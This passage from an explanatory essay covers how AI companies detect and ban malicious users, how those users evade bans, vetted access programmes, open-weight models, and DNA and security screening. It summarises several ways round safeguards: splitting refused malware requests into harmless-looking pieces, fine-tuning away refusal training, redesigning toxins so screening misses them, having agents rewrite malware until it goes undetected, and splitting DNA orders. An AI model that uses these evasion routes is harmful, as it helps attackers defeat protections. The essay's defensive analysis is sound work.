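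But removing accounts rarely ends an operation. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta has been removing since 2022, went quiet for over a month in early 2026 and came back in March with ads aimed at Hungary's election. Meta says it usually blocks the campaign's ads before anyone sees them. The people behind Doppelganger have since started several smaller campaigns with different tactics, including one aimed at Armenia's election that used AI-generated personas.

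### What gets a chatbot user banned

AI companies have less user behaviour to study than social platforms do. Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, points out that most chatbot conversations involve only one person. There are no reshares or crowds of accounts pushing the same post. Companies can still compare accounts with one another and with evidence from elsewhere.

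OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company has banned more than 40 networks since February 2024. Many of the banned users' requests look harmless, such as translating a text or correcting code, so OpenAI looks for patterns instead of judging single exchanges. In one case, ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious software. The users then asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminals partly because the users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel.

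Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a similar procedure. The company's investigators start from detection tools, tips and public sources, work out what the user was doing and, where possible, who the user was, and then ban the accounts. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 6.5% had used it to move deeper into a network they had already broken into.

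The share of users whom Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. These figures cover only the 832 accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail, and Anthropic assigned the ratings itself, so better investigation could explain some of the rise.

The number of different techniques an attacker uses has traditionally been a sign of how dangerous they are, but it has nearly stopped being useful because the model now supplies the knowledge. The least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic now finds it more informative to check whether someone has built software that lets the model carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help. That sign may not last either, since Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes that anyone can download attack frameworks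 that do much of this.

These reports don't include how many honest users lost their accounts by mistake. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, studied the rules of 14 generative AI tools and users' discussions of them on Reddit. The rules were often vague about how to appeal, and users were frequently frustrated by moderation errors and the support they got afterwards. People go to Reddit to complain, so this doesn't measure the error rate, but it suggests that wrongly banned users may struggle to recover their accounts.

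### Where banned users went

Several banned groups continued operating. OpenAI banned a Russian marketing operation called "Stop News" in 2024 and found it again the following year, when it was using ChatGPT to write video scripts and other companies' tools to make the videos. Anthropic banned a group that OpenAI had already banned under the name "A2Z". A Chinese network kept posting on X after losing its ChatGPT accounts.

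OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia or China, but users there hide their location with VPNs, which route a connection through another country. Others steal access. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group took AI access keys from companies they had broken into, and used one for about three weeks to attack other targets. Activity on that key would at first have looked to Anthropic like a legitimate customer's.

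OpenAI links one ChatGPT user to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help planning a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, already under way. Other reports mentioned running DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese open-weight models, on the organization's own computers.

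The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by two weeks at most, and possibly not at all. The campaign then failed for other reasons. The user reported that platforms took down almost 200 of its accounts within days, and the videos OpenAI found had single-digit views. OpenAI knew about this only because the user kept coming back to ChatGPT for editing, which is an argument for watching some accounts before banning them.

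People who could use an open-weight model don't always do so. Two Chinese operations that OpenAI banned in 2026 had used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not tell why they preferred it. Neither company publishes how many banned users return or move to a competitor. The cases show that both happen, but a user who quietly switched to running a model at home would never appear in a threat report.

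Anthropic says only one of the misuse cases in its latest report involved its most capable models. That case was an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic says the safeguards on its most capable models greatly limit harmful cyber work. Timing may also explain part of why so few cases involved them, because the report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and Fable 5 came out in June 2026.

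### Proving who you are

Under *vetted access*, a developer keeps its restrictions for the public but relaxes some of them for people who have shown who they are and why they need the help. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organizations access to powerful models for defensive security work. In mid-2026, Anthropic was extending it to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. OpenAI announced a programme for vetted life scientists alongside GPT-5 in August 2025 and one for cybersecurity in February 2026.

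These programmes assess the person rather than the request, so they rely on credible identities being hard to obtain. A scanned document is no longer good evidence of identity. Scammers whom OpenAI banned had used ChatGPT to make a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association. Checking with the association would expose the card, much as sender authentication exposes a forged email address, but it takes longer and requires somebody to keep a reliable register.

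A genuine record of reporting flaws can mislead too. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had also broken into and extorted. If this is true, a programme that admitted people on such a record might have admitted him.

Suppose 10,000 honest researchers and 20 criminals apply, and the check admits 95% of the researchers and 10% of the criminals. It turns away 500 researchers and lets in two criminals. Two more fraudsters would do little harm on an email service, but two people seeking help with a biological weapon could do a great deal. A stricter check would turn away more researchers, probably starting with those who have no well-known employer. A check that looked for a corporate security department would miss volunteers such as some of curl's maintainers.

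Applicants also lose privacy. They may have to hand over identity documents and describe confidential work, and a developer that wants to catch abuse will probably monitor how they use the model. These records would be valuable to thieves. In one of the breaches Anthropic describes, criminals took hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers from a technology company. A similar theft from a vetted access programme could reveal who works on which pathogen or unpatched flaw.

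### Models anyone can download

None of these measures applies to an open-weight model running on someone's own computer. Its developer can't ban the user, see the requests or install a patch, and the user can switch off any separate safeguard classifier. A restriction on a hosted model therefore prevents misuse only until an open-weight model can do the same job.

Two estimates from late 2025 suggest that open-weight models take months to catch up with the best models. The research group Epoch AI put the average gap between the best open-weight models and the best models of any kind at about three months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put it at four to eight months. By these estimates, if a hosted model gains a dangerous ability in January, an effective restriction on it will matter until some time between April and September.

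The gap is an average over general tests, so a particular dangerous skill could take longer to spread. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware, although people can rent it. No gap remains for work that open-weight models already do well. Writing insulting posts about a politician doesn't require anything close to the best model, so ChatGPT's refusal to help with the Takaichi campaign was unlikely to stop it.

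Developers can try to build safeguards into a model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can undo refusal training by training the model further on examples of compliance, which takes little data or money. Removing dangerous material from the training data works better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered information related to biological threats out of the training text for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text and did no worse at unrelated tasks.

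An attacker would therefore have to gather a lot of specialist text and pay for the training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for instance through a search tool. They were also small by current standards. Filtering doesn't help against cyberattacks, because a model needs to know how software fails in order to repair it.

### Controls after the model

Someone with instructions for making a virus still has to make it. Most laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, many of which check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. Open-weight models can't produce physical DNA, so it remains scarce however good they become.

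Comparing sequences with a list has the same weakness as hash matching, because it checks a surface feature, the sequence, which can change while the protein still works. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Wittmann and colleagues used open-source AI tools to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins, changing their sequences while probably keeping them functional. Screening software missed many of them. After its developers patched it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team tested this on computers and did not make the toxins. Much screening is also voluntary, so a buyer can avoid it by finding a company that doesn't screen.

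For cyberattacks, the equivalent control is to repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Meta says AI found four times as many high-severity flaws in some of its code as traditional scanners did. But the work that remains after a flaw is found can take a long time, as curl's backlog shows. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic describes criminals racing to exploit newly patched flaws on computers whose owners had not yet installed the update.

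Attackers have also automated their work. Anthropic's report describes a Russian espionage group that had AI agents check whether security products recognized its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware until it passed. Spammers adapt to filters in the same way, but the agents need almost no human labour. This favours repairing the flaws that attackers exploit over trying to recognize their attacks.

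### Do lessons from platforms apply to AI?

Many people who have worked in trust and safety, the profession that deals with abuse on platforms, think AI companies are repeating the platforms' history. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) writes that platforms took years to start sharing information about terrorists, and that adding safety after a product's release costs far more than designing it in. She thinks AI is spreading too fast for anyone to relearn these lessons slowly. In *Learning from the Past to Shape the Future*, Sullivan (2023) argues that what the profession has learned still holds for generative AI.

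Forum AI provides the best evidence for this view. Moderators first built classifiers for words and images, but users evaded them with misspellings and coded language. Moderators then found that behaviour, such as the speed and pattern of resharing, was a far more reliable signal. AI developers who began with refusals and later added investigations of whole accounts have made a similar change. The essay also acknowledges that private conversations lack the best of these signals. Its author wants most of the investment to go into training models to use good judgement, and works for a company that evaluates models' answers.

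The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach nearly the opposite conclusion and would put most defences outside the model. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that nobody can make a model safe in isolation, because harm depends on who uses an answer and for what. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or phishing. The dangerous part is usually the link or attachment, which is available to the email service but not to the model.

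The history of fraud supports their argument. Banks can act on the account that receives a payment, and email services can act on the domain that sends a message, whichever model wrote the message. The argument also explains why Anthropic's cyber classifiers block so much legitimate work.

The main objection is that all this experience comes from harms that happen constantly. An email service can let through 1% of spam, study what it missed and do better the next day. Nobody can improve a defence against engineered pandemics that way. If 50 capable groups each make one attempt and a safeguard independently stops 99% of attempts, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. On this view, a developer should restrict dangerous biological knowledge in the model even if that produces many false positives, because no later correction could undo the harm.

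Vykhrest accepts part of this objection, writing that AI's potential harm is different in kind because advanced systems can act as well as spread what people post. She includes help with weapons among the risks. But the objection doesn't show that the model is the best place for the defence. If DNA screening independently stopped 90% of the attempts that got past the model's safeguard, the chance of at least one success would fall from about 40% to about 5%.

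That calculation depends on the two barriers failing independently, and they might not. A model that would explain how to grow a virus might also explain how to split the DNA order so that no single company recognizes it.
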